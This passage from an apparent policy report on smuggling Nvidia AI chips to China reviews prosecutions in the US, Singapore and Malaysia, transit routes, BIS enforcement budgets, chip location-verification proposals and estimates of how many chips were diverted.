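*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides chip smuggling into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment. Barath Harithas, a former Singaporean diplomat, wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The cases fit these stages well. Hsu's lie to Lenovo belongs to procurement, the SANDKYAN labels to customs evasion, and Company-1's alleged repackaging to transshipment.

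In a 2024 study published before any of the five prosecutions, Harithas concluded that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because smugglers can combine tactics from different stages. But the number of available tactics doesn't show how many people use them.

Harithas wanted the US government to certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved logistics companies, which would report to BIS any shipment that did not arrive on time. He wanted to move from blacklists to "a system of inclusion built on preapprovals" because a blacklisted front company can vanish and reappear under another name, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

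The reporting rule might have exposed ALX Solutions, whose Singapore customer did not exist at its stated address. It would probably have missed the Company-1 case, because the servers in that case did reach the declared buyer and allegedly left afterwards. Certification would not have helped in the Florida case if the accused, a licensed Nvidia distributor, knew he was supplying a smuggling scheme.

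### Malaysia

In these cases, Malaysia is both a declared destination and a staging point where goods are held or given new paperwork before being shipped onward. ALX's shipments went to forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore, and Janford's alleged exports passed through Malaysia and Thailand.

Malaysia also has a large and apparently genuine data-centre industry, which gives smugglers cover. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion worth of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist. Almost $2 billion of that came in March. These figures don't show how much was smuggled, since data centres need many GPUs and Malaysian operators say they comply with American rules. But a smuggled shipment worth $10 million would have been only about half of one per cent of March's total.

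The Malaysian government had few powers over this trade until 2025. In March of that year the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia could act on tip-offs but still lacked a legal framework for enforcing AI chip controls on Washington's behalf, according to Teoh's *What KL Can Do to Align With Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Later in 2025 the government began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

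Customs officers have since used the new rule at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they announced the seizure of 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) gives the value in Singapore dollars. The shipping papers listed Malaysia only as a transit point. On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the airport's free trade zone, declared as electronic components and worth about $12.1 million, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026).

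The October shipment was travelling between two Asian countries. Customs named neither, so there is no public evidence that it was bound for China. Officials suspect that the same syndicate handled it and a similar attempt in June, and they link the syndicate to at least five cases with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures alone come to about 102 million, so the other cases were presumably small.

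### The case against Greg Lui

Malaysia is also central to a US prosecution that began after Moolenaar's statement. On 29 September 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, California. Agents arrested him two days later. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, all of which are still allegations. Each conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the smuggling charge up to 10.

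*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives the fullest account of the scheme. Prosecutors say that Lui and others used Earthmade to buy restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without licences. False documents allegedly named permitted users and destinations.

In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over a thousand servers, or more than 8,000 GPUs if each held eight, but prosecutors have not published a number.

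Between January and October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying goods and have no reason to pay for the goods themselves, so these two were presumably passing on somebody else's money. Their payments cover about 59 per cent of the $300 million, and the source of the rest does not appear in published accounts.

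A co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China, which is unusually direct evidence of their destination. But it may be difficult to use at trial. American courts generally admit a conspirator's statements against the other members only if the speaker was trying to further the conspiracy, and telling an official about the diversion hardly does that. Prosecutors may need the co-conspirator to testify.

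An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the published account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. The Justice Department did not name the servers' manufacturer, but Kovar found that Earthmade's website offers mostly Super Micro servers and one Dell.

### Thailand

In two of the cases, Thailand was the destination only on paper. Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly ordered servers in the names of two Thai companies, but both deals fell through before anything shipped. Hsu told Lenovo that his second, larger order was for use by an AI company in Thailand, and BIS stopped the first part of that order in Atlanta.

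Other goods may actually have passed through the transit countries. Prosecutors say Janford sent GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm. If that identification is correct, Thailand was the declared destination for servers worth $2.5 billion, more than in any other case in this report.

The Thai government does not appear to have prosecuted anyone over these shipments. The main new obstacle is the American licence requirement of November 2026.

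### Singapore

Singapore has been both a declared destination, as on ALX's $28.5 million invoice, and a transit point, as when a courier flew Hsu's first order there and then on to Hong Kong. Its reputation as a smuggling hub also comes partly from a misunderstood statistic. Nvidia billed 22 per cent of one quarter's sales to customers in Singapore, which made it look like the company's biggest market after the United States. The Singaporean government said in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. A company can pay from an office in Singapore for servers shipped directly to a data centre elsewhere, and most of Nvidia's customers there evidently do.

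Singapore's government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but will act against fraud and dishonesty used to evade them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' statement of 12 November 2026, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) reports that Singapore Customs and the trade ministry gave companies a similar warning in April 2025.

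That policy shaped the prosecution that followed police raids in February 2025. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia group; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national linked to a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Servers made by Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Malaysia might not have been the final destination.

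Wei and Woon allegedly conspired with Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors are describing what this report calls a pass-through buyer. Li allegedly told Super Micro twice that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them out (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

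Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026. In July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life with false representation. They also added money laundering charges against the Aperia executives and a fraudulent trading charge against Li. Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow valued at S$55 million (about $43 million). Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of his gains on a house, according to a related report listed by Tan (2026) in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*.

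In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. He faces 41 charges, apparently one per transaction, and up to ten years in prison on each. The case now involves five people and six companies, and no verdict has been reported. CNAS valued the case at $390 million in 2025, before Shi was charged.

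Prosecutors in Singapore have charged people with lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus, or with profiting from the lie. They have not charged anyone with exporting chips to China. Because they can win without showing where the servers ended up, guilty verdicts would leave that question open. The charges against Shi trace the servers one sale further than the earlier charges did, but not as far as a Chinese customer.

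Accounts also differ on how the investigation began. Tan links it to an American inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties. Shanmugam said it began with an anonymous tip and that no country had asked for it. Both may be right, because American lawmakers were publicly pressing Singapore in the same weeks.

The investigation also covers Megaspeed. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, and the next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would keep investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

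### Taiwan and Hong Kong

Taiwan was mainly a staging point. Super Micro shipped American-assembled servers to its own facilities there before delivering them to Company-1, which is ordinary for a manufacturer. In the Texas investigation, the paperwork for the A100s that agents detained listed Taiwan as a new destination after the agents' visit. Taiwan also makes the chips, so a GPU may start there and pass through again later.

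Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in a server case in August 2026. The company blog SoftwareSeni mentions a raid in the port city of Keelung and describes Taiwan as a former "passive transshipment waypoint" that became an "enforcement frontline" that year. The blog is a weak source, but the indictments support its general point about the shift toward enforcement.

Hong Kong is usually the last stop before mainland China, though US export rules treat it as part of China. Hsu's first order went to Hong Kong, and companies there paid both Hsu and ALX.

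Hong Kong's government has said that it won't enforce unilateral American sanctions (Pomfret and Martina, 2024, *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*). Singapore's formal position is similar, but Singapore has prosecuted people for lying to suppliers, and no comparable Hong Kong prosecution is known. The article covers goods bound for Russia, including $17.6 million worth of Nvidia products shipped through Hong Kong and mainland China in 2023. Some goods that reach Hong Kong are therefore shipped onward, so a delivery there does not prove that a Chinese company used the chips.

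### Fifty shipments in the trade data

Criminal cases cover only the routes that investigators have followed. In September 2026, researchers at C4ADS instead searched trade data for exports of restricted Nvidia GPUs to China. They found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The consignments averaged $268,000, less than the price of one of Lui's servers. Their three-year total was under 3 per cent of the value of what prosecutors say left Company-1 for China in about three weeks.

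The difference is probably due in large part to the method. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so the 50 shipments are ones whose exporters described the goods more or less honestly. The count would miss GPUs declared as "adapters" or "computer components", and people moving hundreds of servers have the strongest reason to misdescribe them. C4ADS fairly wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, but the data cannot show by how much.

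On the other hand, some of the 50 may have been lawful, since trade records would not normally show whether BIS had licensed a shipment. Few licences existed for these chips in those years, so most of the 50 were probably unlawful, but C4ADS wrote only that the chips "likely" reach Chinese users through such routes.

In an earlier search of trade data, All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found a smaller set of similar shipments. The six consignments of A100s and H100s were worth $642,060 and bound for two Chinese companies. A Vietnamese company called Etron sent 24 A100s to a Hong Kong firm in two batches, in July and October 2024. The group linked Etron to a Chinese company of the same name, so this may have been one business moving equipment between its own offices. Some of the six shipments may also be among C4ADS's 50, so adding the totals could count them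 twice.

### Is it one network?

The same few countries appear in almost every case, and some writers have concluded that the cases are connected. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from BISI, a British institute for intelligence and security studies, treats two of the March 2026 cases as a sign of an organised ecosystem rather than individual actors. Dennis describes four prosecutions as "the same route" and "one playbook", in which a front company buys the chips, false papers name an end user, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the chips on to China.

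The schemes are similar, but that is little evidence that they were organised together. Anyone avoiding a licence has to lie about the product, the destination, the recipient or the use, so unconnected smugglers would devise much the same plan. They would also choose the same countries, because sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand didn't need a licence and demand for servers there was believable.

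The cases are more alike in outline than in detail. Hsu's first order reached Hong Kong with no sign of a Southeast Asian broker, while later shipments in the Texas investigation had paperwork for an air freight facility near Toronto. Unlike the others, the Super Micro case allegedly depended on insiders at the manufacturer. The shipments C4ADS described went partly through Vietnam and India, neither of which was on the routes in the five prosecutions.

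People, companies or bank accounts that turn up in more than one case would be better evidence of a single network, and there is some evidence of this kind. Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company, allegedly links Hsu to Gong's crews in the Texas investigation. Malaysian customs officials believe that one syndicate was behind at least five of their cases, though they have not published the evidence. Megaspeed is under investigation in Singapore alongside other companies, and prosecutors in New York accuse Shao of working on its behalf. None of this ties the Florida, Los Angeles and Texas cases to one another, and no defendant in the five US cases or the case against Lui is charged in more than one of them.

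Super Micro's servers are the most common link between the cases, but they are weak evidence that the cases are connected. The company supplied ALX, Company-1 and Aperia, and CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes it as the likely seller in the Thailand case. Super Micro is one of the largest makers of AI servers, so unconnected buyers would often buy from it. Other orders went to Lenovo, Dell, Asus and Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

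The evidence has a bigger gap at the Chinese end, because published accounts of the charges seldom name the final customers. One large buyer could have used several rings that knew nothing of each other. From what is public, the smugglers are best described as a few separate groups, some of them well organised, that served the same market and exploited the same rules, so breaking up one group would not necessarily affect the rest.

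The route is even weaker evidence against the governments along it. Malaysia did not require permits for these exports until 2025, and its customs officers have since seized servers at the airport. Singapore is prosecuting people who allegedly lied to American suppliers, even though it does not enforce American controls. Hong Kong's refusal to enforce US sanctions makes it a convenient last stop, but published accounts of the charges include no allegation that officials there, or in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Taiwan, helped the smugglers.

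## What "disrupted" means: chips stopped and chips already gone

When Moolenaar said the Trump administration had disrupted several smuggling rings, he could have meant four things. Agents may have seized chips before they left the United States. They may have arrested people whose chips had already reached the customer. A government may have closed a route, for example by requiring export permits at an airport. Or fewer chips may now be reaching China overall. Criminal cases can show seizures and arrests, but the effect on China's AI companies depends on the overall flow.

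An arrest removes an experienced smuggler and may frighten others, but it doesn't bring back a server already running in Shenzhen. Closing a route may only shift the trade to another one. Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025. Late that year, sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe to Hong Kong, according to unnamed people cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026).

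### What the five cases stopped

The table starts with the case in which the most chips had already gone. The amounts in the third column are allegations, except in the Texas case, where Hsu has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Stopped | Already gone | From alleged start to charges or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | No seizure known | At least $510 million worth of servers | About two years |
| Operation Gatekeeper | More than $50 million in goods and cash | About $50 million worth of GPUs, by prosecutors' estimate | 12 months |
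| ALX Solutions | No seizure of chips known | Exports worth "tens of millions of dollars" | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | 400 A100s | 26 months |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two orders for 1,250 servers, which fell through | Nothing | 34 months |

On these figures, at least $580 million worth of hardware got out. This total counts ALX's exports at $20 million, the least that "tens of millions" can mean, and Janford's A100s at about $3 million. Agents seized a little over $50 million in goods and cash, less than a tenth as much. But the Super Micro case accounts for about 87 per cent of the $580 million, and no jury has ruled on that allegation. The other cases account for roughly $73 million.

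The total stopped rises to about $380 million if it includes orders that fell through, still well short of $580 million. The US attorney in Houston said law enforcement had kept about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas. The first Thai order was worth $170 million, and the second would add about $113 million at the same price per server. But a failed order doesn't necessarily keep chips out of China, because the buyer can try again, as English allegedly did within about three months using a different Thai company's name.

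The first Thai order ran into trouble about a year before Trump returned to office, so his administration can't take credit for stopping it.

All five rings were therefore "disrupted" in the sense that prosecutors charged people. Only the Texas case involved a large known seizure.

### How the schemes came to light

Few of the cases have a public account of what first alerted investigators, but the court papers show which checks exposed parts of each scheme. The first Thai deal ended before anything shipped because the seller and the chipmaker asked questions. In the ALX case, an American official in Singapore looked for the customer named on a $28.5 million invoice and found no such company. Payments from China and Hong Kong contradicted the paperwork in the ALX and Texas cases, and messages on seized phones allegedly showed what the people at ALX knew.

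A seller can question a customer before shipping, but investigators usually get phones and bank records later, when they are more useful for convicting people than for recovering goods. Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China.

In the Texas case, agents stopped part of an order in Atlanta about four months after Hsu started buying. A warehouse company's representative and an employee at Yuan's firm later helped them watch the goods in New Jersey and intercept them.

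In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who give BIS credible information about smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The bill still had to pass the House. An earlier case suggests that outside tips can matter a great deal. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), Huizenga said that the components Huawei diverted from TSMC in 2024 were enough for about 1.5 million of its best AI chips. He said the US government found out only because a technology blog told BIS.

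Investigators often keep quiet while they identify the other participants, so a long gap before charges doesn't necessarily mean they were slow. But the trade can continue in the meantime, as it allegedly did for seven months after customs checked an ALX shipment.

### The agency that has to catch them

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement figures below come from Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, and those for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

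| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The request includes 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A former senior BIS agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents. An operation like the one in New Jersey, with an undercover agent, a watched warehouse and three trucks to intercept, could occupy much of an office that size.

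The overseas staff may have grown quickly. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler's figure of 25 a year later covers "enforcement officials", which may be a broader category, so the number of inspectors may not have doubled. He didn't say how many of the 25 work in Asia. Even if most do, they have to cover Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and they are responsible for every other controlled product as well as chips.

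Kessler did not say how many inspections take place each year, which would be more informative than the headcount. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls end-use checks, the bureau's inspections of foreign buyers, a "critical element" of its work. Without a count of the checks on AI servers, it is hard to judge how likely a pass-through buyer is to be inspected.

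Congress may not approve the whole increase. Huizenga said that for fiscal 2026 the administration asked for 77 per cent more and the House supported it, but the Senate agreed to only 23 per cent. Money alone may not be enough. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Commerce Department improve its workforce planning.

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), compared the $122 million enforcement budget with the $2.5 billion Super Micro case in CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). The $2.5 billion is the total of Company-1's purchases, and the company may have diverted much less. But even the $510 million that prosecutors have quantified is four times the budget, which also has to cover enforcement for chipmaking equipment, design software and everything else BIS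 controls.

### Tracking the chips

Moolenaar's preferred remedy is the Chip Security Act. According to the House Select Committee on China's November 2025 summary, the bill would require location verification for advanced AI chips, make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that no other device has. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light needs roughly 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be slow. A smuggler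 can also disconnect the chip. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s.

Dummy servers would not defeat this method, because a replica can't sign an answer and moving a sticker onto it doesn't move the key. If the Company-1 allegations are true, the method could have shown months before the audit that servers were missing. It would not have stopped the first shipments, but it would have given the seller a reason to refuse the next order.

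Nvidia opposes both tracking chips and adding kill switches that could disable them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that attackers could exploit either feature, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government scheme for access to encrypted communications that was abandoned in the 1990s after serious security flaws emerged. He also said that phone-finding software is a poor comparison because it is optional. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the same security concern.

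The kill-switch objection doesn't apply to this bill. In his testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Alperovitch described the bill's location requirement as an investigative tool that would not stop a chip from working, wherever it is. He also said his own design doesn't need a GPS receiver or communications function inside the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that ping-based verification protects privacy and would help BIS focus its limited resources. The objection about security flaws is harder to dismiss because no one yet knows which mechanism the Commerce Department would choose.

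Whether tracking is feasible is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and might show which country the chips are in, but a smuggler would have no reason to turn it on.

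The bill may turn out weaker than the term "location verification" suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal background, quotes this text and objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. The objection is a good one, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for this kind of visit by filling a warehouse with replicas.

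The quoted text may have another gap, because it requires the mechanism on chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Hao Global and Janford bought their chips inside the United States, supposedly for domestic customers or a domestic business. Unless manufacturers put the mechanism in every chip they sell, a front company could still buy one without it and export it illegally. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

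The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week after the Super Micro indictment. The indictment gave the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July its supporters expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip bills (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to this on 3 December, and congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

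Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks he would have to sign it because he wants the military spending. The head of an AI safety advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

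### Fining companies and checking buyers

Alperovitch also wants BIS to rely more on civil penalties, which require less evidence than a criminal conviction. BIS could fine a company, bar it from exporting or publicly name it, and the government could stop buying from it. A civil case could end sooner than a prosecution like Liaw's, which began in March 2026 and has its next court date in May 2027.

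Kessler said BIS's monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties had already doubled again by July 2026. The largest settlement he listed was $252 million from Applied Materials, for illegally transshipping chipmaking equipment. The company agreed to annual audits covering 2026 and 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*.

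None of the three settlements Kessler listed was for smuggled GPUs. His only AI chip example was the Super Micro indictment, a criminal case. A practical reason for the difference is that a fine or an export ban would have meant little to Hao Global, which had almost no assets, or to Janford, which was allegedly a front. Applied Materials has money, a reputation and lawful exports to protect. Civil penalties would put more pressure on manufacturers and distributors, but only if those companies had broken a rule. Lenovo's sale to Hao Global was domestic and needed no licence.

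FDD wants Congress to make sellers more responsible through stricter due-diligence laws. Burnham argues that export law focuses on the moment goods leave the country and lets Chinese companies buy restricted chips inside the United States. Stricter requirements at the point of sale would let prosecutors act before the goods reached customs. FDD also wants to limit Chinese companies' access to American AI chips wherever those companies are.

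The Thai orders are the best evidence for this proposal, because the seller's questions helped stop a $170 million deal. The other cases show its limits. Lenovo's compliance team asked Hsu who would use the chips, and he lied. Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly had to contend with one of the company's founders. Janford's supplier allegedly knew what was going on. A ban on sales to Chinese companies in the United States would also have changed little if the buyers were already using American companies as fronts.

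Due diligence is most likely to help when the seller checks something the customer can't easily fake. English allegedly signed two certificates, so a signature isn't enough. Comparing the order with the customer's data-centre capacity, as Grunewald did for OBON, would be harder to get around, especially if the data centre confirmed the figures. But this would slow some legitimate sales, and the seller could lose orders to less careful competitors, so sellers have little reason to adopt such checks unless the law requires every seller to.

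### Are fewer chips getting through?

Smuggling had not stopped by December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators that month he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The year before, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". His admission is more credible because Nvidia has an interest in playing the problem down, but he did not say whether smuggling had grown or shrunk.

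The most direct evidence of a reduction would be a fall in the number of chips arriving, but nobody has a reliable count. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) notes that senators were still pressing Huang on how many chips had been diverted. The next best indicator is the black-market price in China. If smugglers bring in fewer chips while demand stays the same, the price should rise.

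Black-market prices rose in 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that Chinese buyers were repurposing gaming GPUs. Both changes suggest that newer AI chips had become harder to get, since few buyers would compete for A100s if they could easily find H200s. In December, Radar Digital's *Nvidia chip smuggling migrates to Europe and RTX 5090 rises 150%* (2026) reported that the price of the RTX 5090, a powerful gaming card, had risen 150 per cent in five months on China's grey market. It also reported that the new European routes carried fewer processors and required smugglers to assemble the servers locally.

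This is evidence that smuggling became harder in 2026, but it doesn't show how much the prosecutions contributed. James attributed the June increase to a customs freeze as well as the crackdown. Chinese demand for computing power may also have grown, which would push up prices even if just as many chips were arriving.

A better measure would be the gap between the price of a chip in China and its price in a place such as Singapore. Growing worldwide demand would raise both prices, while a tighter blockade would widen the gap. The June figures show why the price in China isn't enough. If the A100 servers held the usual eight GPUs, they cost about $3,400 per GPU before the increase, less than half the $7,800 at which American agents valued A100s in 2025. Either the servers had fewer chips or A100s were not scarce in China before the increase. To link a wider gap to prosecutions, researchers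 would also need to find that it widened soon after arrests, for the types of chip the ring had been supplying, and while Chinese customs policy stayed the same.

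## How many chips reached China

Prices may show that smuggling has become harder, but they don't measure how many chips it has supplied. Moolenaar said in his April statement that estimates of China's illegally obtained chips ranged from "tens of thousands" to "several hundred thousand", but he didn't name a source or say what period the estimates covered.

The closest match for the range is the 2025 CNAS report, which estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and "several hundred thousand" chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The low end could also come from an older Epoch AI article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which put smuggling that year at tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia GPUs. The range did not come from the documents published for the hearing. The House Select Committee on China gave no total in the report it released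 that morning, and Alperovitch counted chips only in the Florida case.

If Moolenaar's range came from CNAS, it was fifteen months out of date by April 2026. Those months included the three weeks in which prosecutors say $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published thirteen days after the hearing, gives a fuller estimate. Its central figure is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, or about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China.

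### Dollars, chips and H100-equivalents

That figure is not directly comparable with Moolenaar's, because it is in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit of computing capacity, and he was counting chips. Analysts convert a chip to H100e by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. An A100 comes to about 0.3 H100e and a B200 to about 2.5, so 1,000 B200s have nearly eight times as much computing capacity as 1,000 A100s. The 400 A100s in the Florida case come to only 126 H100e.

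Dollar figures are harder to convert into chip counts because some are for whole servers and others for the chips alone, and the price also depends on who is selling. Epoch AI suggests that chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, about 2,000 chips that had cost roughly $50 million resold for $103 million.

H100e is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Nvidia's H20. Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running trained AI models, because it has so much memory bandwidth. For that use, H100e understates China's legal supply and so overstates the smuggled share.

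### Counting chips on their way to China

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain, and its resale estimate starts with dealers inside China. Both leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The chips in these allegations total about 282,000 H100 equivalents.

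| Source of the chips | Chips | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1's purchases from Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's audit | 50,000 | About 111,000 | 39% |
| Singapore case (Aperia and Li Ming) | About 15,600 | About 15,600 | 6% |
| Three brokers interviewed by journalists | About 9,200 | About 9,200 | 3% |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Under 1% |
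| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | Under 1% |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Under 1% |

Only the Hao Global number comes from a guilty plea. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal puts the number of GPUs believed to have reached China at 1,776, fewer than the 2,200 that $50 million would buy at Hsu's average price. The ALX figure is much less certain because the court documents mention only a little over 200 H100s.

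The Singapore chip counts look like conversions from dollar values. The two entries total $390 million, the value Singapore prosecutors gave for the case in 2025, and both work out at $25,000 per chip. Nobody in that case is charged with exporting chips to China, so these entries show more about what suppliers sold than about what reached Chinese buyers.

The table includes four of the five cases that fit Moolenaar's statement, leaving out the Thailand case because nothing shipped. The four total about 144,500 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 98 per cent of that, and the other three cases for about 3,500 combined.

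The total for these cases therefore depends almost entirely on how much Company-1 diverted. Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 H100e covers all $2.5 billion in purchases, while prosecutors have specified $510 million. If the chip mix was the same, $510 million would have bought about 29,000 H100e, bringing the four cases to about 32,000 H100e, or roughly 20,000 chips.

Epoch AI assumes that half of all Company-1's chips were B200s, but the $510 million batch may have held a larger share. Even if the whole batch was B200s, at about $37,500 per chip, it would come to only about 34,000 H100e, and the four cases together to about 37,500 H100e.

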